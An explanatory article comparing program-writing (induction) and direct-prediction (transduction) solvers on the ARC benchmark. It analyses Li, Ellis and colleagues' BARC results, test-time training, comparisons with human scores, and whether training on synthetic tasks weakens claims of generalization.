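# Induction and transduction on the ARC benchmark, and what the success of each implies

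## What are induction and transduction, and how does each solve an ARC puzzle?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of 1,000 grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. He meant it to measure intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle, or task, follows its own unstated rule. The solver receives a few solved examples and has to produce the answer to a new case. In induction, an AI system first works out an explicit rule, nearly always as a computer program, and then runs it on the new case. In transduction, the system goes straight from the examples to the answer. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) made a controlled comparison of the two approaches by training the same neural network design to do each.

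### The puzzles

An ARC grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell holds one of ten colours. A task usually has two to five demonstration pairs (input grids with their correct outputs) and one test input, though occasionally there are two or three test inputs. The solver must construct the whole test output, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. A solver may make two attempts at each test input, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on that year's public competition.

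ARC tasks require no language or facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: understanding that cells can form objects and that shapes can touch or contain one another, counting small numbers, and simple geometry. Children usually have this knowledge before age four. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Chollet published 400 training tasks, which show the format and exercise the core knowledge, and 400 harder evaluation tasks, on which developers test their systems locally. He kept the remaining 200 hidden. Competitions score entries on 100 of these hidden tasks, called the private evaluation set. *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (Melanie Mitchell, 2024) notes that entries must run without internet access. Commercial models cannot do this because they run on their makers' servers. The organisers test them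 on a semi-private set, which is unpublished but is sent to those servers, at some risk of leakage. ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection from 2025 in the same format, has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

### One task, solved twice

The training task with the code 1b2d62fb shows two patterns of maroon and black cells, side by side, with a vertical blue bar between them. The output is the size of one pattern, and its teal cells mark the positions that are maroon in neither. Here is a miniature version with two-by-two patterns, where M stands for maroon, B for blue, T for teal and a dot for black:

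```
          Pair 1         Pair 2         Test

Input     M . B . .      . M B . .      M . B M .
          . . B M .      . M B M .      . M B . .

Output    . T            T .            ?
          . T            . .
```

Induction, as Li and colleagues define it, means finding a function *f* that turns the demonstration inputs into the demonstration outputs, and then computing *f* of the test input. Their own Python program for this task amounts to four instructions:

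1. Find the column in which every cell is blue.
2. Cut out the pattern on its left and the pattern on its right.
3. Make an all-black grid of the same size as the left pattern.
4. Colour a cell of that grid teal wherever neither pattern has maroon.

Run the program on pair 1. The top-left position is maroon in the left pattern and the bottom-left position is maroon in the right one, so only the right-hand column turns teal, which is correct. In pair 2 only the top-left position escapes maroon on both sides, and again the output matches. On the test input the top-left position is maroon twice over and the bottom-right once, which leaves the other two:

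```
. T
T .
```

Early ARC solvers looked for programs by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. In Li and colleagues' system, a language model writes Python programs instead. The system samples many candidates, discards every one that fails on any demonstration pair, and runs the rest on the test input.

A transductive solver predicts the output grid directly, without first writing a program. The network receives the same grids as text, one colour word per cell, and writes the answer in the same notation, for example "black, teal, new line, teal, black". At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the demonstration pairs, the test input and the cells it has already written. The system then searches for the complete grid *y* that maximises *t*(*y* | demonstration pairs, test input), where *t* is the trained network, and returns the most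 probable one it finds. The network may well compute something equivalent to "find the blue bar" along the way, but it does not output an instruction that anyone could read or run again.

So the difference is whether the solver produces a function. Either kind of solver can use a neural network, and either can look at the test input early, as the program-writing model does in Li and colleagues' experiments. The boundary is not sharp, though. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) describe transduction as inference "from particular to particular", but note that their own transductive procedure implicitly describes a general rule. Any procedure that yields an answer for every possible input does this, but transduction does not make the rule explicit.

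### What the demonstration pairs can check

A large practical advantage of an explicit rule, written as a program, is that the solver can test it on the demonstration inputs, whose correct outputs it already has. If the program gets even one cell wrong, the solver can discard it and try another, and it can do this thousands of times without help. But if no program fits all the pairs within the available computing time, a purely inductive solver has no answer.

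As Li and colleagues point out, direct prediction, by contrast, can always produce a most probable grid, but the demonstration pairs can't be used to check it. The prediction is only for the test input, and the solver doesn't have the correct output for that input. One could hide the output of a demonstration pair and see whether the network predicts it correctly. Success would be some reason to trust the network on this task, but it wouldn't directly test the submitted grid.

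Passing the check does not make a program right, however. Replace the fourth instruction above with "colour a cell teal wherever the two patterns match". The new program reproduces both demonstration outputs, because in both pairs every matching position happens to be black on both sides. In the test input the top-left position is maroon on both sides. The patterns match there, so the new program colours it teal and returns this:

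```
T T
T .
```

Both programs fit every pair, so the pairs give no reason to prefer one, and neither program is obviously simpler. A third pair with a cell that is maroon in both patterns would show which program is right. Without one, the solver can use its two attempts to submit both answers. This particular ambiguity is unlikely in a full-size puzzle. If each cell is maroon or black with equal chance, two 15-cell patterns will have no position that is maroon in both only about once in 75 cases.

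Real tasks also contain coincidences that let more than one rule fit the examples. In one task from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), a red box turns blue when blue lines reach it, but the examples don't show whether the lines must pass through the box or only touch it. The paper's solver used one reading for its first attempt and the other for its second. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the sampled programs that fit every demonstration pair still gave the wrong test output. One of these programs chose a shape's new colour by counting its cells, with yellow for up to ten, green for 11 to 20 and so on, which matched the few examples but failed on the test. Voting removes some of these errors, because on about half of the tasks with such false fits, most of the fitting programs still agreed on the correct grid.

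### Test-time training

Transductive solvers can get more out of the demonstration pairs through test-time training, which has become central to their success on ARC. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's competition, describes this as fine-tuning a pretrained language model on the demonstration pairs of the task being solved, which in effect creates a different variant of the model for each task.

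In the miniature task, this method first hides the output of pair 2 and treats that pair as the test, with pair 1 as the only demonstration. This gives a practice question with a known answer. Hiding the output of pair 1 instead gives a second question. The method then makes altered copies of both questions, for instance by exchanging maroon for green and teal for red throughout, or by turning all the grids a quarter turn. Next, it adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each of which raises the probability that the network assigns to the correct hidden outputs. Finally, the adjusted network receives the original pairs and the real test input, and predicts the test output. No step uses the true test output.

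Research groups differ on whether to tune one model for all the tasks or tune separately for each. Li and colleagues tune one model on about 12,000 practice questions pooled from all the evaluation tasks, plus 10,000 training examples from elsewhere. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, instead train a separate adapter for each task, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the unchanged model. They found that a single shared adapter made ARC results worse. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, also restart from the same base model for each task. On one consumer graphics card, their tuning takes 12 seconds per task for the smaller model and 51 seconds for the larger.

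Test-time training may not count as transduction, because it adjusts the network to the demonstration pairs, much as a program search adjusts its candidates until they fit. Chollet and colleagues describe the tuned weights as a task-specific solver program, and the tuning as a counterpart of program synthesis that operates on weights rather than symbols. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts that test-time training makes learning part of inference, but distinguishes the tuned weights from a program because the system consults them for an approximate answer and cannot execute them exactly.

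The second description suits the question here better because a tuned network has just trained on the demonstration outputs, so reproducing them is weak evidence that it has the rule. A program that merely stored those outputs in a table would deserve the same suspicion, but a four-line program is too short to hold such a table. Tuning also doesn't supply information that the pairs lack. No practice question made from the miniature task contains a doubly maroon cell, however the task is recoloured or rotated. The pairs therefore leave the same ambiguity for the tuned network as for the program search, and the network resolves it according to biases from its earlier training.

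### The argument before 2024

The case for transduction is older than ARC. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) credits its first explicit statement to Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. Vapnik argued that someone who needs only a few particular answers should not first solve the harder problem of finding a rule for all possible inputs. In the miniature task, for example, if the test input had contained no doubly maroon cell, the two rival programs would have given the same output, and any effort spent choosing between them would have been wasted.

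The principle did not guarantee better answers. When Gammerman and colleagues tried a transductive method on 100 handwritten twos and sevens, it made five errors and left one digit undecided, while a standard method that learns a general dividing rule made one error. Their method did add a measure of confidence in each prediction.

A larger comparison clearly favoured programs. Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) studied spreadsheet tasks in *RobustFill*, such as turning "john Smith" into "Smith, John". (They call direct prediction "induction", which differs from current usage, and program writing "synthesis".) They trained two nearly identical networks on the same artificial examples, one to write short text-processing programs and the other to write the output text directly. They tested both on 205 real spreadsheet problems, each with four solved examples and six blanks to fill. The program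 writer filled all six blanks correctly in 81% of the problems, and the direct predictor did so in 53%.

Most of that gap came from checking candidates against the examples. The two networks performed about equally well when the program writer could produce only one candidate. It pulled ahead when it could generate 100 and keep one that fitted the examples. Extra candidates didn't help the direct predictor, because it had no way to choose among them. The scoring also widened the gap. A program tends to get all six blanks right or none, while direct prediction often gets only some right. The program writer's lead shrank to about ten percentage points when each blank was counted separately. Since most ARC tasks ask for a single output, this smaller lead is probably the fairer guide to what to expect on ARC.

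Program search led on ARC for the first few years. The winner of the 2020 competition searched over a purpose-built set of grid operations and solved about 21% of the 100 hidden tasks. Mitchell reports that the top two entries combined reached 31%. The team MindsAI then took the lead with test-time training, scoring 34% in 2023 and 43% by mid-2024. Cole and Osman, two of the method's developers, write in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) that the transductive half of Li and colleagues' work descends from their method.

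In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had the language model GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs per task and revise the most promising dozen, then chose answers by vote. He solved about half of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. The earlier 34% record came from the private set, where his method could not run because it needed internet access and too much time, so his score was not a new record, as some readers thought. The ARC scores of mid-2024 could not show whether writing a program or predicting the grid was the better approach, because the models, training data and test sets all differed between the two.

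## What did Li, Ellis and colleagues build, and what did they find?

Li and colleagues, a team co-led by Kevin Ellis's group at Cornell University, needed many thousands of ARC-like tasks, each with a known program and known output grids, to compare the two approaches fairly. Chollet's 400 training tasks were too few and didn't include programs.

### Making the training tasks

The team first wrote Python solutions to 100 of the ARC training tasks by hand. Each file, which they call a seed, opens with an English comment that describes the puzzle and how to solve it. It then defines two functions. `transform_grid` turns an input grid into its output, and `generate_input` produces new random inputs for the same puzzle. For the blue-bar task, `generate_input` would have to draw two patterns of equal size with a blue column between them, because a grid of random colours would contain no bar for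 the rule to act on. The seeds share a library of routines, for example to detect symmetry or extract objects, but a program may use any other Python code.

A language model then "remixes" the seeds into new tasks:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the descriptions of several seeds and writes a description of a new puzzle.
2. A search finds the seeds whose descriptions most resemble the new one. The language model reads those seeds and writes both functions for the new puzzle.
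3. The computer runs the new `generate_input`, passes each grid through the new `transform_grid`, and stores the resulting pairs. A runtime check removes code that does not work.

A program generates the grids for each synthetic task, so an exact rule accounts for all the task's pairs. Asking a language model to write the grids directly would not ensure this, and Li and colleagues doubt that a model could write such intricate grids without mistakes. The transductive network, which never writes a program, is therefore trained entirely on grids that programs generated. If the choice of training tasks favours either approach, it probably favours induction.

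### Training the two networks

Both networks start as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Li and colleagues fine-tune one copy to output programs and the other to output grids. Each copy learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the right answer:

```
transduction loss = E_D [ −log t_θ( y_test | x_train, y_train, x_test ) ]

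induction loss    = E_D [ −log i_θ( f      | x_train, y_train, x_test ) ]
```

Here *x_train* and *y_train* are the inputs and outputs of the demonstration pairs, *x_test* is the test input, *y_test* is its correct output, and *f* is the program that generated the task's outputs. The vertical bar means "given". *t_θ*(...) is the probability that the transductive network assigns to the correct grid, and *i_θ*(...) is the probability that the inductive network assigns to the text of the correct program. The letter *θ* stands for a network's adjustable weights, and each network has its own. *E_D* is the average over *D*, the collection of synthetic tasks. The negative logarithm is zero when the right answer has probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

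The two formulas differ only in the target, which is a grid for the transductive network and a program for the inductive one. The probability of a grid is the product of the probabilities of its cells, so a network that is 99% sure of each cell in a ten-by-ten grid gives the whole correct grid a probability of only about 37%. A four-line program, by contrast, stays four lines long however large the grid is. The inductive network is handicapped during training because only the one stored program counts as correct, although many other programs would do the same job. At test time, any program that fits the pairs is accepted.

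### Combining their answers

At test time the inductive network samples *B* programs, numbered *f_1* to *f_B*. The ensemble then follows this rule:

```
F = { f_b(x_test) : 1 ≤ b ≤ B and f_b(x_train) = y_train }

If F is not empty:  answer = a random member of F
If F is empty:      answer = the grid y with the highest
                             t_θ( y | x_train, y_train, x_test )
```

If at least one program reproduces every demonstration pair, the ensemble uses induction and answers with a test output from such a program. Otherwise, it uses the transductive network's most probable grid. In their larger runs, Li and colleagues choose among the fitting programs' outputs by majority vote.

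Because the ensemble tries induction first, it can miss tasks that the transductive network would have solved. About 9% of programs that fit a task's examples get the test output wrong, and when every fitting program for a task is among them, the ensemble never uses the transductive network.

### The controlled comparison

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained both networks on the same 100,000 synthetic tasks, made from 100 seeds. They tested the networks on the 400 public evaluation tasks, with two attempts at each. Induction sampled 2,048 programs per task and solved 11.07% of the tasks. Transduction used a search that kept the 20 most promising partial grids at each step, and solved 13.5%. The ensemble of the two solved 19.5%.

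Neither approach was far ahead, but each failed on most of the tasks that the other solved. The paper's diagram of this result marks each solved task without giving totals, but the percentages limit the possible overlap. They correspond to about 44 tasks for induction, 54 for transduction and 78 for the ensemble. Since 44 and 54 add up to 98, which is 20 more than the ensemble's total, the two approaches can have had at most about 20 solved tasks in common.

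A small overlap is weak evidence on its own. If two solvers each succeed on about one task in eight and their successes are unrelated, they will share only about six tasks. Two networks of the same kind might also solve different tasks because their training began from different random settings. Li and colleagues tested this second possibility by training many networks of each kind from different random starts and comparing which tasks they solved. Successes correlated strongly among networks of the same kind, but there was no strong correlation between the two kinds. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 0.4% of the time if the kind of network made no difference.

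This is the best evidence in the study that some tasks suit programs and others suit direct prediction. *ARC Prize 2024* notes that researchers had seen signs of this split since late 2023, but in systems that differed in many other ways. The result differs from that of Devlin and colleagues, whose program writer was simply better than direct prediction on spreadsheet tasks. Li and colleagues point out that their tasks use a richer range of functions.

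The comparison was not fully controlled, however. According to their listed training settings, Li and colleagues trained the inductive network through small added adapters but adjusted all the weights of the transductive one. Repeating the training from new random starts would not remove the effect of that difference. The two approaches also used different amounts of computing at test time, and only induction could check its candidates. The experiment therefore compares two complete methods that share a base model and a set of training tasks, and doesn't isolate the effect of the output format.

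### The larger systems

Li and colleagues next trained on more data and gave the systems more computing time. They call the resulting systems BARC. The first run used 200,000 tasks from 160 seeds, with the stronger GPT-4 writing the descriptions. The second used a mixed collection of about 400,000 tasks. The scores below are all for the public evaluation set with two attempts.

| Training tasks | Programs sampled per task | Induction | Transduction | Transduction with test-time training | Ensemble |
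|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,048 | 11.07% | 13.5% | – | 19.5% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 30.5% | 19.25% | 29.75% | 43.25% |
| About 400,000, mixed sources | 20,000 | 38% | 29.125% | 43% (with reranking) | 56.75% (with reranking) |

Test-time training alone raised transduction's score in the last row from 29.125% to 39.25%. Reranking, which reorders the candidate grids before the system chooses its two attempts, brought it to 43%.

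The last row is no longer a controlled comparison, because only transduction received test-time training and 100,000 examples from Re-ARC, a set of programs that generate new examples of the public ARC training tasks. Transduction's five-point lead over induction therefore doesn't show that direct prediction is the better method. The middle row is more informative because that run did not include the Re-ARC examples. In that run, induction led by 11 points before test-time training and by less than one point after it.

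### How much the two overlap

The paper does not give the number of tasks that both large systems solved, but its scores imply an upper limit. On 400 tasks, the two systems' scores of 38% and 43% correspond to 152 and 172 tasks, which add up to 324. The ensemble's 56.75% corresponds to 227 tasks. If each of those 227 was solved by at least one of the two systems, then at most 324 − 227 = 97 tasks were solved by both.

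The totals don't support reading "complementary" to mean that each approach is good at what the other finds hard. If success with one approach had no bearing on success with the other, both would fail on 0.62 × 0.57, or about 35%, of the tasks. Together they would solve about 65%, with some 65 tasks solved by both. Solvers that specialised in each other's failures would solve more than 65% together, but the ensemble solved only 56.75%.

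There are two possible reasons for the shortfall. Some puzzles may be hard for both approaches, or the ensemble may have lost correct grids by trusting a wrong program that happened to fit the examples. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* gives some support to the second. It reports that BARC's transductive network solved 42.2% of the tasks that its program-writing inductive model solved, hardly more than the 39.3% it solved across all tasks.

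The successes of induction and transduction thus look roughly unrelated rather than opposed. This is still notable, because one would expect a puzzle that is easy for one solver to be easier than average for another.

### Which tasks suit which approach

Li and colleagues used ConceptARC, a collection of tasks in the ARC format, to see what kinds of task each approach handles well. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes the 480 tasks as systematic variations on basic ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the tasks test whether a solver has grasped a concept, but are fairly easy for people.

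Induction did better on groups such as counting, while transduction did better on perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical or whether something is nearer the top or the bottom. This makes sense because a program can count cells in one line of code without miscounting, but "more horizontal than vertical" has no single definition for an irregular shape. One could compare the shape's width with its height or look at the direction of its longest line, but each definition will fail on some drawings. A network can combine several such cues instead of relying on one.

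Transduction also did well on ConceptARC as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest this is because each task illustrates just one concept, whereas induction's main strength is combining several. *Exactness at Inference* offers a reason for that strength. When each step of a program computes exactly what it should, the steps can be chained safely, but errors accumulate when one approximation feeds into another. For example, a network that got each of three successive steps right 90% of the time would get all three right only about 73% of the time.

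The explanation is plausible, but the ConceptARC results cannot confirm it. ConceptARC's tasks are both easier and simpler in structure than ARC's, and the study did not vary the number of concepts while holding difficulty fixed. The networks in this test also came from the mixed-data run, so the extra Re-ARC examples may account for part of transduction's advantage.

Other kinds of task show a similar pattern. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) compared direct prediction by a language model with the output of a randomly chosen program that fitted the examples. Direct prediction was better on text-editing tasks and one-row versions of ARC puzzles, while programs were better on Python programming exercises. The paper attributes direct prediction's advantage to pattern recognition and world knowledge, and the programs' advantage to the algorithmic nature of the exercises.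 However, each exercise had 50 test inputs, compared with three or four for the other tasks. A direct predictor can make a mistake on any of the 50, while a correct program gets them all right, so the number of inputs may explain some of the difference.

### How the systems compare with people

Li and colleagues compare their ensemble's score of 56.75% with human scores of 60.2% for the average person and 97.8% for the best. Both human scores come from *H-ARC*, by LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), who recruited about 950 people online to try the public evaluation tasks. Each person was assigned five tasks, and about ten people tried each task. The 60.2% average is for two attempts. Because many participants dropped out, LeGris and colleagues also give a range of 52.4% to 65.4% for the average, depending on how the missing attempts would have gone. The ensemble's score falls within that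 range.

The "best human" figure is the share of tasks that at least one of the roughly ten participants solved within two attempts. It shows that nearly every task is solvable by someone, but no individual achieved that score.

Li and colleagues also sorted the evaluation tasks into five equal groups by how many people had solved them. Although the systems matched the average person overall, they did better than people on the hardest fifth and worse on the easiest fifth. In between, they roughly followed human performance. Li and colleagues infer that some rules are short in Python but hard for people to see, and that prior knowledge makes other puzzles, which the synthetic tasks do not cover, effortless for people.

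Some of this crossover comes from sorting the tasks by human performance. People must score low in the class containing the tasks they did worst on and high in the class containing the tasks they did best on, so even a solver that scored 50% in every class would beat them on the hardest tasks and lose to them on the easiest. With only about ten people per task, some tasks will also have landed in the hardest class because those people happened to do badly. The result does show that different tasks are difficult for the systems and for people, but it is not good evidence that the systems are especially capable on hard problems.

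### Why the difference should disappear in theory

Li and colleagues end by noting that the difference between the two networks is puzzling. A transformer, the type of network they use, can approximate any function if it is large enough, so in theory both networks should converge on the same answers with unlimited training tasks.

The reasoning becomes clearer if we suppose that each network has reached the lowest possible loss. The inductive network then gives every program its true probability, given the pairs and the test input, under the process that generated the tasks. The transductive network gives every output grid its true probability. But the test output is simply *f*(*x_test*), so the second set of probabilities follows from the first:

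```
P( y | x_train, y_train, x_test )
    = sum of P( f | x_train, y_train, x_test )
      over all programs f for which f(x_test) = y
```

In the miniature blue-bar task, suppose that the rule "neither pattern has maroon" has probability 0.7 and the rule "the patterns match" has probability 0.3. The ideal transductive network would give the corresponding grids those same probabilities. It would choose the same grid as a vote among an unlimited number of sampled programs, without writing any programs itself. Li and colleagues mention a similar equivalence in older machine learning, the "kernel trick", where fitting a function and comparing a new case directly with the training examples can give the same predictions.

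Li, Ellis and colleagues do not explain why the difference persists in practice, but some reasons seem likely. A few hundred thousand tasks is far from unlimited data. The theorem about transformers concerns what some sufficiently large network could represent, and an eight-billion-parameter network may never learn it. The inductive network also relies on Python for the computation, and Python can repeat a step as often as the rule requires. The transductive network has to do the computation itself, with a fixed amount for each cell it writes.

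If the difference comes from such practical limits, better training should shrink it, and there is some evidence that it does. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, a stronger form of test-time training raised the score of BARC's transductive network from 39.3% to 53%. The network also solved 73.5% of the tasks that the program writer had solved, up from 42.2%. If the program writer's total was the 152 tasks of the large run, about 48 of the 55 tasks that the network gained overall were tasks that the program writer had already solved. Many of the tasks that had seemed to require a program had only been too hard for the earlier version of the network.

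## Does training on synthetic ARC-like tasks undermine claims of generalization?

ARC is meant to reward solvers that can handle puzzles unlike any they have seen. BARC's networks were trained on up to 400,000 synthetic puzzles in the same format, so their scores might reflect that training more than an ability to generalize. The same concern applies to other strong ARC systems, many of which also train on synthetic tasks.

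### The objection

The argument rests on Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced ARC. It runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. A test score measures only the skill.
2. Developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or by adding training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that treats each new situation like the most similar one it has stored. With enough stored situations it could play any video game, although it barely generalizes at all.
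3. A test of intelligence must therefore limit both knowledge and data. It should be impossible to practise for, and it should avoid tasks for which developers can produce new examples at will.
4. A program that generates ARC-like tasks supplies practice in bulk, and the people who write it supply knowledge of what ARC tasks are like. A high score after such training is therefore weak evidence of generalization.

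Chollet gives a schematic formula for the first step:

```
intelligence  ~  average over tasks of

                 skill × generalization
                 ----------------------
                  priors + experience
```

"Generalization" here means how far a task departs from what the system and its developer were prepared for. Training on 400,000 tasks makes the denominator larger, so the same score produces a lower value. But nobody can calculate that value for a real ARC solver, and Chollet lists the lack of any measure of generalization among ARC's weaknesses.

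The fourth step, the one that applies to BARC, is the most open to dispute. Chollet criticised video-game benchmarks whose level generators let developers sample as much training data as they like. But people made the ARC tasks by hand, so there is no official generator to copy. BARC's generator is Li and colleagues' guess at what ARC tasks are like.

Chollet also suggested that a solver could start from a hand-written programming language that expresses core knowledge, and could learn from solutions to the training tasks which programs are likely. BARC's seeds and Python library are similar to this. The amount of practice is harder to defend, because Chollet wanted a test that requires only a "human-sized amount" of it. At one minute per task, 400,000 tasks would take a person more than three years of full-time work.

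### What different kinds of data could give away

Recoloured and rotated copies of existing tasks are the synthetic data that reveal the least about the test tasks. A copy of the blue-bar task might have a yellow bar running across the grid instead of down it. Such copies reveal a test task only if it is a rotated, mirrored or recoloured version of a training task.

Re-ARC, introduced in Hodel's *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024), provides an example generator for each of the 400 training tasks. If a task's original examples happened to share a feature that the rule did not require, such as the grid size or the number of objects, Hodel let it vary. The generators can produce endless examples but no new rules. Re-ARC still shows that ARC missed one of its design goals, which was to use tasks that "do not lend themselves well to artificially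 generating new data".

BARC's remixes contain new rules. From the blue-bar seed, a language model might invent a task that marks the cells that are maroon in both patterns. If a test task used that rule, the network would already have practised it. ARC-Heavy is Li and colleagues' set of 200,000 remixes from 160 seeds. ARC-Potpourri adds their earlier remixes and the Re-ARC examples, bringing the total to about 400,000.

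All 160 seeds solve training tasks. When the team added the last 60, it chose training tasks that its earlier models still did poorly on, so the evaluation tasks did not guide the choice. The evaluation tasks could still have influenced the synthetic data indirectly, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions for ARC-Heavy and could have been trained on the public evaluation tasks, which had been online since 2019.

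Basing training data or a system's design on the evaluation tasks themselves undermines claims of generalization the most. Li and colleagues do not accept the 2020 competition winner's public score as a fair comparison, because the system's designer had looked at those tasks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* raises a smaller concern. Akyürek and colleagues had a language model write task descriptions and then generate new tasks from them. One appendix mentions descriptions of both training and evaluation tasks, while another mentions only training tasks. If the first is accurate, their public score could be somewhat inflated, though their score on hidden tasks would not be.

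### Are the 160 seeds the real training data?

Li and colleagues ask whether training on 400,000 synthetic problems is cheating, and answer that the true training data are the 160 seeds. On this view, the remixes are like dreams in which a system rehearses variations on what it already knows. BARC does a great deal of computation in advance to turn 160 annotated solutions into a network that can solve new tasks. They conclude that it uses data efficiently, but not computing power.

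One of their experiments supports this. When they varied the number of seeds and the number of remixes separately, scores soon stopped rising with more seeds but kept rising with more remixes. They conjecture that each seed introduces a few core concepts, and that after enough seeds the system has seen essentially all the important ones. If so, extra remixes would give the system more practice with concepts it has already seen.

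Another experiment counts against it. Li and colleagues repeated their 100,000-task comparison, using GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions but not the code. Induction's score rose from 11.07% to 18.78%, a gain of about 31 tasks, while transduction's rose from 13.50% to 15.25%, a gain of seven.

If the seeds were the only source of knowledge, it is hard to see why using a more knowledgeable model to write the tasks would help so much. Li and colleagues describe GPT-4's tasks as richer and more diverse, which suggests that it added ideas that weren't in the seeds, though it may only have made better use of them. The networks also began as copies of Llama, which had already learned to program from a large body of code. BARC therefore started with 160 seeds, a hand-written library and at least two pretrained language models, all of which count as prior knowledge or experience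 in Chollet's formula.

The inductive network probably benefits more from seeing a wider range of programs because it has to write them. Transduction's seven-task gain is small enough to be chance. The objection may therefore apply more strongly to induction, at least regarding the language model's contribution.

### The drop on hidden tasks

Hidden tasks test generalization more directly. The full BARC system needed too much compute to run in the competition, so Li and colleagues entered a reduced version without test-time training that sampled only a few hundred programs per task. It scored 36.5% on the public evaluation set and 19% on the private one. Its transductive part fell from 32.25% to 18%, and its inductive part from 14% to 4%.

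A drop like this could mean that the system had somehow been prepared for the public tasks, or that the private tasks are harder. Other systems' scores help to separate these explanations. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) gives two scores for the 2024 system by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann. Akyürek and colleagues combined their test-time training with BARC's two networks and submitted the combined system for testing on the semi-private set.

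| System | Public tasks | Hidden tasks | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced BARC | 36.5% | 19% | 52% |
| 2020 winner, hand-written program search | 39% | about 21% | 54% |
| Akyürek and colleagues with BARC | 61.9% | 47.5% (semi-private) | 77% |
| Franzen and colleagues | 72.5% (100 tasks) | 56.5% | 78% |

Every system scored lower on hidden tasks than on public ones, including the 2020 winner, which did not train on synthetic tasks. Its drop may be partly due to its designer having looked at the public tasks. The two systems that kept most of their scores had both trained heavily on synthetic tasks, so synthetic training is a poor explanation for the drop. BARC's remixes were made from the training tasks, so they should help equally on both evaluation sets unless the public set resembles the training tasks more closely.

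The private tasks are probably harder, but that may not explain all of BARC's drop in score. If difficulty alone had lowered every system's score by about a quarter, the reduced BARC would have scored about 28%. It scored 19%. With only 100 private tasks, that is roughly two standard errors lower. One possible reason for the larger drop is that the reduced BARC did not use test-time training, while the two systems that held up best did.

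### Experiments that change the training data

Akyürek and colleagues tested the value of artificial tasks by removing one source at a time from the fine-tuning data. The full mixture had Re-ARC examples, geometric transformations such as rotations and reflections, and tasks from 6,426 generators that a language model had written. They fine-tuned a network on each version, applied test-time training, and compared scores on 80 public evaluation tasks. The score fell when they removed the geometric transformations and rose when they removed the model-written tasks.

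So this system's success did not come from the newly invented tasks, which were the most suspicious data. Such tasks may still be useful, however. With the same test-time training, the team's own network solved 47.1% of all 400 tasks, while BARC's transductive network solved 53%. The two networks differed in more than their training tasks, but BARC's far larger set of remixes is a likely reason for its lead. The ablation is also small enough that a few tasks either way could change the ranking.

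Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, wanted to know exactly what a solver had and had not practised. He built 14 training tasks from simple operations: flipping a grid, shifting its cells by one place, and turning coloured cells green. Seven test tasks used the same operations in new combinations, such as shifting right and then recolouring. He then compared two solvers:

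- A program search ran each instruction as soon as it had chosen it, and looked at the resulting grid before choosing the next. It solved 80% of the test cases.
- A transductive network with test-time training solved 10%. Ouellette trained it from scratch, without a language model's prior knowledge, and left out any flips and rotations that would have turned a training task into a test task.

When Ouellette put the flips and rotations back, the second solver's score rose to 36%. One test task shows why. It shifts everything to the left, which no training task does, but a training task that shifts everything to the right becomes exactly this task when its grids are rotated 180 degrees. The score on that task rose from zero to 90%. Also starting from a pretrained language model raised the overall score to 90%, but the same model reached only 50% without test-time training. Ouellette concludes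 that test-time training mostly brings out what a network has already learned, and he found no good evidence of networks learning new kinds of task on the spot. He also doubts that Akyürek and colleagues showed generalization to new kinds of task, since their transformed tasks may overlap with the evaluation set.

The leak is real, but it isn't obviously cheating, because a network that learns about symmetry and rotation from rotated copies has gained something human solvers already have. Chollet lists both among the core knowledge that ARC assumes, and a person who can shift a pattern right needs no practice to shift it left.

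The comparison also favours the program search. Ouellette designed its programming language, which had the parts needed for every test task, whereas the network had to learn to recombine operations from just 14 rules. BARC's networks saw hundreds of thousands of rules, so they might have learned to recombine operations better. Without search, the network behind Ouellette's program solver also scored only 10%, so most of the solver's success came from trying programs at test time rather than from training.

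### Systems that practise less

Synthetic tasks don't seem to be necessary for a good score. CompressARC, which Liao and Gu describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), solves 20% of the public evaluation tasks without them, about the same as the BARC ensemble that trained on 100,000 remixes. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts a tiny network from random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone. The training looks for the shortest description that reproduces the known grids, on the principle that a short description is more likely to have captured the rule.

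CompressARC also involves preparation. Liao and Gu call its architecture heavily engineered, so some of the knowledge that other systems learn from data is built into the network. Chollet's formula treats built-in and learned knowledge alike. Still, the result shows that a solver can generalize from as few as two demonstration pairs without having practised on other puzzles.

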